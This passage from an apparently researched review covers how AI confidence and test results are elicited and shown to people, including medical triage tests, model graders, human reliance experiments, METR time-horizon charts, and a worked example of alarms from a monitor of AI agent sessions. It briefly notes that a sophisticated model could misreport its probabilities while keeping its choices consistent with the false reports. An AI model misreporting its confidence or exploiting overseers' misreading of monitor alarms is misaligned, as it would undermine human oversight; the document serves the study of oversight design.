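Each problem had a short description of a scene, a statement that might be true of it, and a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain seem less likely. The prompt introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model judged the statement with and without the new sentence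 in separate queries. It gave either a single probability or five probabilities with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

The main measure was how far the probability moved in the right direction, averaged over supporting and opposing sentences. Qwen3-8B raised its estimates by 15.9 points after supporting sentences and lowered them by 21.3 after opposing ones, for an average of 18.6. Estimates from all 15 model configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points.

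Presenting the sentence as hearsay reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Some reduction is sensible because hearsay is weaker evidence, so the new wording also changes the information. But all seven configurations in one comparison also moved in the wrong direction more often, which goes beyond discounting the evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened in 7.9% of cases when the sentence was stated as fact and 12.5% when it was hearsay.

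Asking for five estimates made extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) less common in every configuration. The cost in responsiveness varied widely:

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
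| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

With five estimates, OLMo-2-7B moved the wrong way in about 40% of cases, compared with about 16% when it gave one. The list made its answers look more cautious but follow the evidence much less reliably. It made the larger models little or no worse at following the evidence.

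The result also depends on how a researcher reads the list. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved the most, followed by the weighted average and then the simple average. For gpt-oss-120b, these readings differed from a single estimate by +1.7, −2.3 and −5.9 points, respectively. Two teams with identical lists could therefore disagree about whether asking for lists had made the model less responsive.

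A shorter request may have some of the same effect. In a small test, asking for two to four sentences of reasoning before a single number reduced the share of extreme answers from 13% to 9% for GPT-4o mini and from 18% to 11% for GPT-4.1 mini.

These results don't show that the less extreme answers were more accurate, because the problems have a correct direction but no correct probability. In Jhang's earlier experiment on problems with known answers, asking for weights increased the error. Results are also mixed for a related method, in which a model lists several possible answers with a probability for each. Jhang cites a 2023 study in which listing four answers instead of one improved GPT-4's calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third.

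### Forcing a choice in medical triage

Some prompts allow only a choice from a short list of options, not a number. A dispute about medical triage, the decision of how urgently a patient needs care, concerned how much this restriction can matter.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service on 60 cases written by clinicians, with 16 variations of each. The prompt required a short explanation, one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

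ChatGPT Health rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). Those responses were to four case descriptions that covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. In a further test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the service made no such errors in 128 responses.

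The stated confidence was little help in spotting the errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct responses and 76.1% for incorrect ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty.

In March 2026, a group at Macquarie University argued that the test's format had caused the failures. The current version of their critique is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). In one test, they gave a newly written asthma case to five models, 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care, the correct answer, 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they answered in free text, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both Claude, were right every time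 in both formats.

The researchers then repeated the test on the original 60 cases with six models, and the overall result reversed. Two physicians helped prepare the materials, and one of them checked that the patient-style messages kept the facts and urgency of the originals. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
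|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, as in the original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text now looked most dangerous, but the emergency figures still come from only four cases, and every free-text answer that counted as too low was graded C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency room if, say, a blood test was above a certain level. The scale has no letter for that advice, so the model has to round it up or down when it must choose a letter, and the grader has to do so when the answer is free text.

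Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores performance. They now argue that the format strongly affects the measured error rate, but acknowledge that their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had defended the forced choice during peer review, before the critique appeared. A letter can be assigned to a category without interpretation, which makes the scoring reproducible. They acknowledged testing only one prompt and said that forced letters could hide the hedged advice a model would give in conversation. They also expected real messages to produce more errors than their tidy cases. The later results give this prediction mixed support, since patient-style messages lowered accuracy with free text but raised it with letters.

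ChatGPT Health's explanations also make it hard to attribute its errors to the letter format alone. In several asthma responses, it reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences and so was not in immediate danger, then chose C, which matched that reasoning. The critique tested other models through their developer interfaces, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT Health would have done in free text. The 51.6% is best read as a real result for a few difficult cases in one format, and a poor estimate of how often the service would miss emergencies in actual use.

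In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of three small open models. While the models processed a case, simple classifiers could identify emergencies from these states almost equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker when a model selected its answer letter, and internal features linked to medical content were inactive at that point. This is consistent with the format affecting how the model chooses an answer, but the evidence is correlational, and multiple choice helped some models and hurt others.

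### Score scales for models that grade

The models that converted free text into triage letters were acting as graders. Developers often use models to grade essays, chatbot answers and other work with no single correct solution, and the choice of scale affects those scores too.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the grades of 12 people and six models on several scales. Grades were highly consistent within each group, but agreement between people and models was lower and depended on the scale, with the highest agreement on a 0–5 scale and the lowest on 0–10. The 0–5 scale also gave the highest agreement on most of the individual benchmarks.

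This is consistent with the poor results for 0–5 in Dai and Wang's tests, which measured how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones rather than how closely a grader matches human scores. A coarse scale may help a grader match human scores because it gives people and models fewer ways to differ. There is no reason to expect the same range to be best for both tasks.

High agreement within a panel of models can also hide a shared bias. In the essay-grading experiments of *MAGIC* (2025), scores from the model Gemma 3 12B clustered near the middle of the range, while human graders used the full range. If people give two essays 1 and 6, and a model gives them 3 and 4, the model has ranked them correctly but reduced the gap from five points to one. With a pass mark of 5, the model would fail both essays, while the human graders would pass the second.

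The compression appeared whether models graded an essay as a whole or scored separate traits, so splitting up a rubric is not an obvious fix. This comparison is only a limited test of rubric layout, and a better one would keep the criteria and scale fixed and change only their order or arrangement on the page to see whether layout itself affects the grades.

### Whether stated probabilities match choices

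A model's stated probabilities can be well calibrated and still predict its actions poorly. For example, a model might state a 20% chance of disease when asked for a number, then act as though the disease were likely. In February 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues developed tests for this mismatch in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

One can't simply check whether a model diagnoses a disease whenever it states more than 50%. A careful doctor may act on a 20% risk if missing the disease would be much worse than a false alarm. The tests therefore assume nothing about how the model weighs different mistakes. They require instead that the stated probability contain everything the model's choice reveals about the patient:

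P(ill | stated probability, choice) = P(ill | stated probability)

A model might state a 30% probability of illness for many patients but diagnose only some of them as ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They used 200 cases per task and repeated each five times. The models gave a probability in one query and, in a separate query, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

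In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained some information about the patient's condition beyond what its stated probabilities provided. The researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. The reduction also varied widely by task and was about 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

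The answer format may explain part of the gap. If a model rounds both 27% and 33% to 30%, a separate choice can still reflect the difference that rounding removed. Random variation in the stated number would have a similar effect. Correcting the probabilities for overconfidence did not close the gap, which makes sense because recalibration can't restore a distinction missing from the stated probabilities.

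A second test checked whether choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the data from another 6 were compatible with a weaker version of the pattern. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. For the stronger models, a stated probability was a reasonable though incomplete guide to their choices.

These tests also measure something different from coherence. The researchers checked coherence by comparing each model's overall estimate with the average implied by its estimates for subgroups of patients, and models that did well on the tests of choices did not always do well on this one. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing the tests does not prove honest reporting either, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its probabilities and make choices consistent with the false reports.

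## How AI confidence and AI alarms are shown to human supervisors

An overseer who sees "likely (70%)" beside an AI's answer still has to decide whether to accept, check or reject it. Experiments on confidence displays therefore measure reliance, which is how much a person follows an AI system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

Researchers usually have people answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. If the two agree from the start, the person may have ignored the AI completely, so the informative cases are the disagreements. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two measures from earlier research:

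relative AI reliance = share of cases in which the person switches, when they start out wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = share of cases in which the person doesn't switch, when they start out right and the AI is wrong

Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A display that only makes people trust the AI more will raise the first and lower the second, so a study that reports one overall rate of switching can't show whether reliance became more appropriate.

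### Four displays in a skin cancer test

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge photographs of 15 moles, three of them cancerous. An AI system got 12 of the 15 right. Participants first learned the warning signs of skin cancer. For each mole they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer and rating. Each person saw one of four displays:

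| Display | Example | Switched to wrong advice | Switched more when the AI was more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | Answer only | 8 of 18 (44%) | No |
| Raw probability | 82 | 12 of 24 (50%) | No |
| Calibrated probability | 72 | 14 of 23 (61%) | No |
| Calibrated frequency | The AI would call 72 of 100 similar moles benign, and 51 of those 72 would be | 12 of 21 (57%) | Yes |

The raw probability came directly from the AI model. The researchers calibrated it by adjusting it to match how often the model was right on other images.

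Participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the AI, which was right 80% of the time. Most of their own mistakes were false alarms, and they initially called 59% of the moles cancerous. When they disagreed with the AI, participants across all four groups switched to its answer 53% of the time, both when it was right (154 of 289) and when it was wrong (46 of 86). Their accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than they were, not because they could tell its good advice from bad.

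The calibrated frequency was the only display that made people respond to the AI's confidence. When a participant and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's confidence fell by an average of 2.5 points with the frequency, but rose by 10 with the raw probability and by 13 with no confidence display. Participants didn't report understanding the frequency better than the percentages. None of the displays significantly changed how often people switched to wrong advice.

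The evidence that the frequency display helps is preliminary. Each group had only about a dozen people. The key test used 103 disagreements from the frequency group and doesn't seem to have accounted for each person contributing several of them.

The counts were also unusual. If an AI is 72% sure that each of 100 similar moles is benign, it will normally call all 100 benign and be right about 72 of them. Cao and colleagues instead multiplied by the confidence twice, getting 72 and then about 51. A reader can recover the right figure by dividing 51 by 72, but the second count exaggerates differences between cases. A confidence of 60% would give a second count of about 36, and 95% would give about 90. People may have responded to this wider spread rather than to the use of counts.

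Trusting an AI more when it is more confident also helps only if its confidence is a reliable sign of accuracy. The AI called one of the cancerous moles benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer. A participant who relied on that confidence would have been especially likely to abandon a correct answer.

### A good format for a bad number

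A confidence display can fail because people misread the number or because the number is wrong, and a better format fixes only the first problem. The skin cancer test provides little evidence about the second, because calibration changed the displayed confidence by only about eight points on average. The advantage of the frequency display over the calibrated probability must come from the presentation. But no group saw uncalibrated confidence as a frequency, so the study can't show whether a frequency display would make a badly calibrated number more harmful.

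*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) kept the format of an AI's stated confidence fixed and varied how accurate it was. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with an answer suggested by a simulated AI that said it was highly, moderately or slightly confident. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers called the confidence calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated when it was the other way round.

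Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was calibrated and by 2 when it was miscalibrated. Miscalibration made people more likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 out of 4). The difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice was much smaller (2.21 versus 2.09).

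Fregosi and colleagues define calibration more strictly than usual, counting every confident mistake as miscalibrated. Their calibrated cases are those in which the label points to the right decision. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people follow confidence labels, but the 20-point difference does not estimate what recalibrating a real system would achieve. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles could account for some of the difference.

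In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three groups of 42 people had to name the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

| Average confidence | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
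|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct on average) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | | 7.2 points |

Shifting the stated confidence by ten points removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Only about a quarter of people in the two miscalibrated groups noticed the problem.

### Warning people about the number

An obvious remedy is to tell people when an AI's confidence is miscalibrated. Li and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with another 126 people. During a practice phase, participants learned whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also got feedback after each task and a summary of the AI's performance at the end. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

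With the overconfident AI, people accepted less wrong advice than before, but they also rejected more right advice, and their final results didn't improve significantly. They trusted both the AI's confidence and its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as in every other group. People seem to take a warning that an AI is overconfident as a sign that its answers are poor. Since the warning came with feedback, it isn't clear from the experiment which caused the distrust. Either way, a developer who knows that a score is ten points too high would do better to correct it than to show it with a warning.

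Feedback alone can work well when the task is simple enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common on a screen, along with the AI's confidence in that guess. Participants judged whether the guess was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, and the groups differed only in what its confidence meant.

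| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning as a change in how people translate the stated confidence into their own estimate that the AI is right:

log odds of own estimate = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

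The term b is general trust in the AI, and w is sensitivity to its confidence. At a stated 50%, the last term is zero, so only b matters. At the start, people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. After 50 rounds, the fitted values imply that they treated it as about 13% when the AI was overconfident and 92% when it was underconfident. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn because w has to become negative, and 44% of that group never learned it reliably.

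So people can correct for a steady bias without anyone explaining it to them. But the confidence scores in this experiment were far more informative than most real ones, and an ideal judge could have been right 97% of the time. The participants also had no opinion of their own to defend. Most importantly, they learned the truth after every round, whereas someone reviewing AI outputs may hear about a mistake months later or never.

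### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

Some displays describe the system's overall record, as accuracy or as error, and not its confidence in each case.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students diagnose an invented disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common in a tissue sample. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled ten, all of the same kind. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

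On the ten samples that the AI got wrong, the students made errors 13% of the time when told "20% wrong", 20% when told "80% correct" and 29% when given no information. The difference between the two wordings was far from significant, although the order fits the idea that mentioning errors makes people more watchful. Only the "20% wrong" group differed reliably from the group without information, in the second half of the task. These data are too weak to support the abstract's claim that emphasising error worked better than emphasising accuracy. Vicente and Matute also cite an earlier experiment in which the wording made a difference and another in which it didn't.

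A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes had equally inconsistent effects. In a second experiment, it lowered errors on the samples that the AI got wrong. In a third, it made no reliable difference: people made errors on 32% of those samples with the warning and 35% without it, while a group that worked without the AI made errors on only 4%. After the AI was switched off, the warned participants did better, and their error rate was no longer reliably different from that of people who had never seen its advice.

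People may ignore a stated accuracy because they don't understand it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether analogies would help, using a system that was 75% accurate at predicting whether people would repay loans. The analogies compared the figure to something familiar, much as a doctor might compare a treatment to a car alarm, which prevents some thefts but not all. The analogies didn't make reliance more appropriate in a study of 281 people or a follow-up with 248, even for people who were less comfortable with numbers. They had a small effect on how much people said they trusted the system, but not on their decisions.

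The researchers suspect that the participants overestimated their own skill. That would explain why a clearer account of the system's accuracy didn't help, since people need to know both the system's accuracy and their own to decide which to trust, and the display shows only the system's. In earlier research that He and colleagues describe, people agreed with a system in about 75% of their final decisions when they knew nothing about its accuracy, and in only about 80% when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. This small effect disappeared once they had seen the system's actual results.

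### Nine real alarms in 209

Overall accuracy is least informative when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agent sessions, in which an AI system carries out tasks on its own, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless sessions.

A dashboard could describe this in percentages: 0.1% of sessions are harmful, the monitor catches 90% of them, and its false alarm rate is 2%. To find the share of alarms that are real, the overseer then has to apply Bayes' rule:

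0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 0.043

The same facts in counts look like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 9 of 209 alarms, or one in 23, are real. This proportion is the monitor's positive predictive value, and it is low for the same reason as the figure for mammograms. Because natural frequencies help people so much with such problems, counts are the better choice for a dashboard. Printing "about 1 in 23 alarms is real" next to each alarm would spare the overseer the calculation.

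The monitor's accuracy would be a misleading figure to print. It classifies 9,799 of the 10,000 sessions correctly, or about 98%, and a hurried reader could take this to mean that 98% of alarms are real. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%.

Alarms can be worth checking even when few of them are real. An overseer who dismissed every alarm would be right 96% of the time but would miss every harmful session. If missing a harmful session is 100 times as bad as spending the effort to check one, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, and 4.3% is well above that. It is an open question whether printing "1 in 23" would keep people checking or encourage them to stop, because the research on natural frequencies tested whether people could work out the figure, not what they would do after twenty false alarms in a row.

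Counts can also go out of date. If the number of harmful sessions rose to 100 in 10,000, the same monitor would catch 90 and wrongly flag 198, so almost one alarm in three would be real. An overseer still looking at "1 in 23" would take alarms too lightly. For a developer, the most effective improvement is usually to reduce false alarms. With the original 10 harmful sessions in 10,000, cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would make 9 of 29 alarms real, while catching the tenth harmful session would only raise the share from 9 in 209 to 10 in 210.

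### A system that sees the rare case everywhere

An AI system can also distort an overseer's sense of what is common. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, an example of class imbalance. The researchers selected the cases so that each tool was right on 30 of its 60 cases.

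| AI tool | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Mostly dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 |

When people disagreed with the tool that overdiagnosed dengue, they rejected nearly all of its advice, including the advice that was right. This reaction was too broad, though it looks reasonable given the tool's obvious fault.

The tool still influenced them, even though they distrusted it. Compared with the balanced tool's advice, its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. They also chose dengue more often as the session went on, even before they saw the advice for a new patient, so the tool had changed how common they thought dengue was. Similarly, Vicente and Matute's participants who had used the AI without a warning kept repeating its mistake after it was removed.

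The study's results on base-rate neglect are harder to interpret. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue roughly 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers take this lower rate as a sign that people did not neglect the base rate of dengue. It is still far too high for a disease with a handful of locally acquired cases in Europe. However, the simulated data contained equal numbers of patients with each of the three diseases, which contradicted the stated base rate. Someone who took the instructions seriously and never answered "dengue" would therefore have made many mistakes.

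A monitor trained mainly on harmful sessions could plausibly flag far too many harmless ones. Its overseers might then start to dismiss its alarms and also come to think that harm is more common than it is.

### Showing less

An alarm is a simplified display. There is usually a score behind it, but the designer has chosen to show only whether the score passed a threshold. This discards information, which could make decisions worse.

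Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found the opposite in an experiment with 149 loan specialists who had 12 years of experience on average. The specialists approved or rejected real past loan applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. An AI model had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions:

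| Shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The message about a threshold of 50 beat the full score by 4 percentage points, or by 3 after the researchers adjusted for differences between applications. Decisions with that message also took about 7% less time. Messages about the other two thresholds were no better than having no AI, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain.

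Dreyfuss and Hoong's explanation starts from cases in which a specialist would misuse the full score. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, approving is the better choice, but a specialist who gives the AI too little weight may reject the application. The message "above 50" also covers applicants who scored 70 or 90, so it is stronger evidence of repayment than a score of 55, and the specialist is more likely to approve. The message is slightly misleading about this applicant, but it leads to the right decision more often.

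The right threshold depends on the costs. If L is the loss from approving a bad loan and G is the loss from rejecting a good one, approving is worthwhile when

chance of repayment > L / (L + G)

The bonus made the loss from a bad loan equal to the loss from a missed good one, which gives a threshold of 50%. If a bad loan cost four times as much as a missed good one, the threshold would be 80%. A 50% threshold would be far too high for the agent monitor, since even a 4.3% chance of harm justified a check.

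A more serious limit of this experiment as evidence about oversight is that the AI model had all the information in the application, and the specialists' own impressions added nothing to its score. Following the AI every time would have produced 82% correct decisions, more than any display achieved, so the best display was the one that got people closest to doing what the AI recommended. That is a good goal when the AI is better in every respect, but then it is unclear why a human is needed. In Vicente and Matute's task, people working alone were right about almost all of the samples that the AI got wrong, so a display that made them follow the AI's labels more closely would have done harm.

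A designer therefore has to know whether the overseer can see anything that the AI can't. If not, it may be best to show only whether the score is above or below a well-chosen threshold. But if the overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, showing "above" instead of a score of 51 removes the sign that the case deserves a second look. One compromise would be to use three messages, with the middle one for uncertain cases, though this experiment didn't test it.

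When the specialists could choose, 69 wanted the full score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI. Most of those who had performed best without the AI chose not to use it.

### What European law asks of an interface

Once it applies, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

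A provider could arguably meet the awareness part of the duty with a notice that has little effect on decisions. The participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment had read that the AI could be wrong, and they still accepted much of its wrong advice. Correct interpretation is a more demanding standard because a company can test it, for example by showing overseers the alarm screen and asking how many of the next 100 alarms will be real. The article doesn't prescribe percentages, counts or any other format, and Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or specify the skills an overseer needs.

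### From short experiments to professional oversight

Most of these results come from students and online volunteers who spent ten minutes to an hour on an unfamiliar task. There is little reason to assume that professionals read numbers correctly, even though they know more and have more to lose. Most of the physicians in the classic mammography study got the answer badly wrong, and experienced loan specialists made poor use of an accurate score. In the loan study, less experienced specialists did worse alone and gained more from the AI. Men also gained nearly four times as much as women, although the two groups did equally well without it. An average effect may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a particular team.

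The frequency of errors is probably a bigger obstacle. The AI was wrong in 17% to 50% of cases in these experiments, so participants had many chances to notice its errors. In the monitoring example, one session in 1,000 is harmful, so an overseer who reads 50 sessions a day would see a harmful one about every 20 working days. A test with 15 moles or 20 puzzles doesn't show how well people stay attentive over such a period.

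Longer exposure might help if overseers learn what an AI's confidence means, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, but it could also do harm. Vicente and Matute describe a case study in which clinicians' own decisions shifted after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, apparently without their intending it. The findings about arithmetic are most likely to carry over, since one alarm in 23 is real regardless of who reviews it. The size of any effect on reliance is much less certain. A company could measure it directly by mixing known harmful sessions into real ones, at close to their natural rate, and showing different reviewers different versions of the alarm screen for several weeks.

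## Evaluation charts and dashboards

An alarm concerns a single case, but someone deciding whether to use a model at all, or how strictly to regulate it, has to rely on a summary of many test results, usually a chart, a score or a ranking. The best-known chart of this kind, from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, plots each model's time horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the measure. Nguyen and Fithian write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the chart has helped win support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

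### From task results to a time horizon

METR places a model on the graph using tasks whose difficulty it can express in human working time. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a person from a second to about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals are timed as they attempt the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR uses expert estimates for the approximately 29% of tasks that have no usable times.

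The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, gives a formula equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and METR chooses h and β to fit each model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Putting 80% on the left and solving for t gives

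80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Length of task for a person | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
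| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The curve is shallow, so the horizon is a poor guide to where the model starts to fail. According to the fit, Opus 4.5 fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but completes nearly a third of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

The 50% success rate at a given task length is also an average over tasks that the model may solve every time, sometimes or never. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to anyone who plans to let a model retry. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would solve 98% of the tasks. Since GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of them, more attempts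 of the same sort would probably leave the share it solves near two thirds.

### One set of results at 80%, on two axes and as accuracy

Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% threshold but was about level with older models with an 80% threshold. A company that needs reliable work might reasonably care more about the 80% figure, but METR has less evidence for it. METR's January 2026 note on the graph's limitations explains that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't be fitted separately at the top and bottom. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR also found that, until March 2026, a technical setting had made its curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons.

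A 99% horizon would be even more useful for critical work, but the January note estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range. Almost all of the tasks would have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The choice of axis changes a chart's appearance just as much. A linear axis gives every hour the same height, while a logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth forms a straight line. Four of METR's estimates are 4 minutes for GPT-4, 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. On a linear chart that runs from zero to Opus 4.6, the step between the last two models fills 60% of the height, and GPT-4 is barely above zero. On a logarithmic chart that runs from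 GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the same step fills 18%.

People have trouble with logarithmic axes. During the pandemic, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned Americans to see COVID-19 deaths on a linear or logarithmic axis and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84% of those with the linear graph answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and had different policy preferences. A Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues (2020) found no effect on support for confinement, so the misreading is better established than any influence on policy views.

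Neither experiment involved AI. The logarithmic axis is still better for judging whether growth is speeding up, because a bend in a straight line is easier to see than a change in a curve that is already rising steeply. But it also makes the uncertainty look more balanced than it is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper arm of that error bar is eight times as long as the lower one on a linear axis, but only about twice as long on a logarithmic axis.

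The same progress looks modest when plotted as accuracy. If Opus 4.6 had the same β as Opus 4.5, its longer horizon would mean that the success rate rose from 71% to 81% on one-hour tasks and from 43% to 56% on eight-hour tasks. A headline could accurately describe this as either a horizon two and a half times as long or a gain of 10 to 13 percentage points.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say which of these is the true size of the improvement, because no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, claims that a model was a "big leap" or that progress is exponential describe the measure but may not describe the ability behind it.

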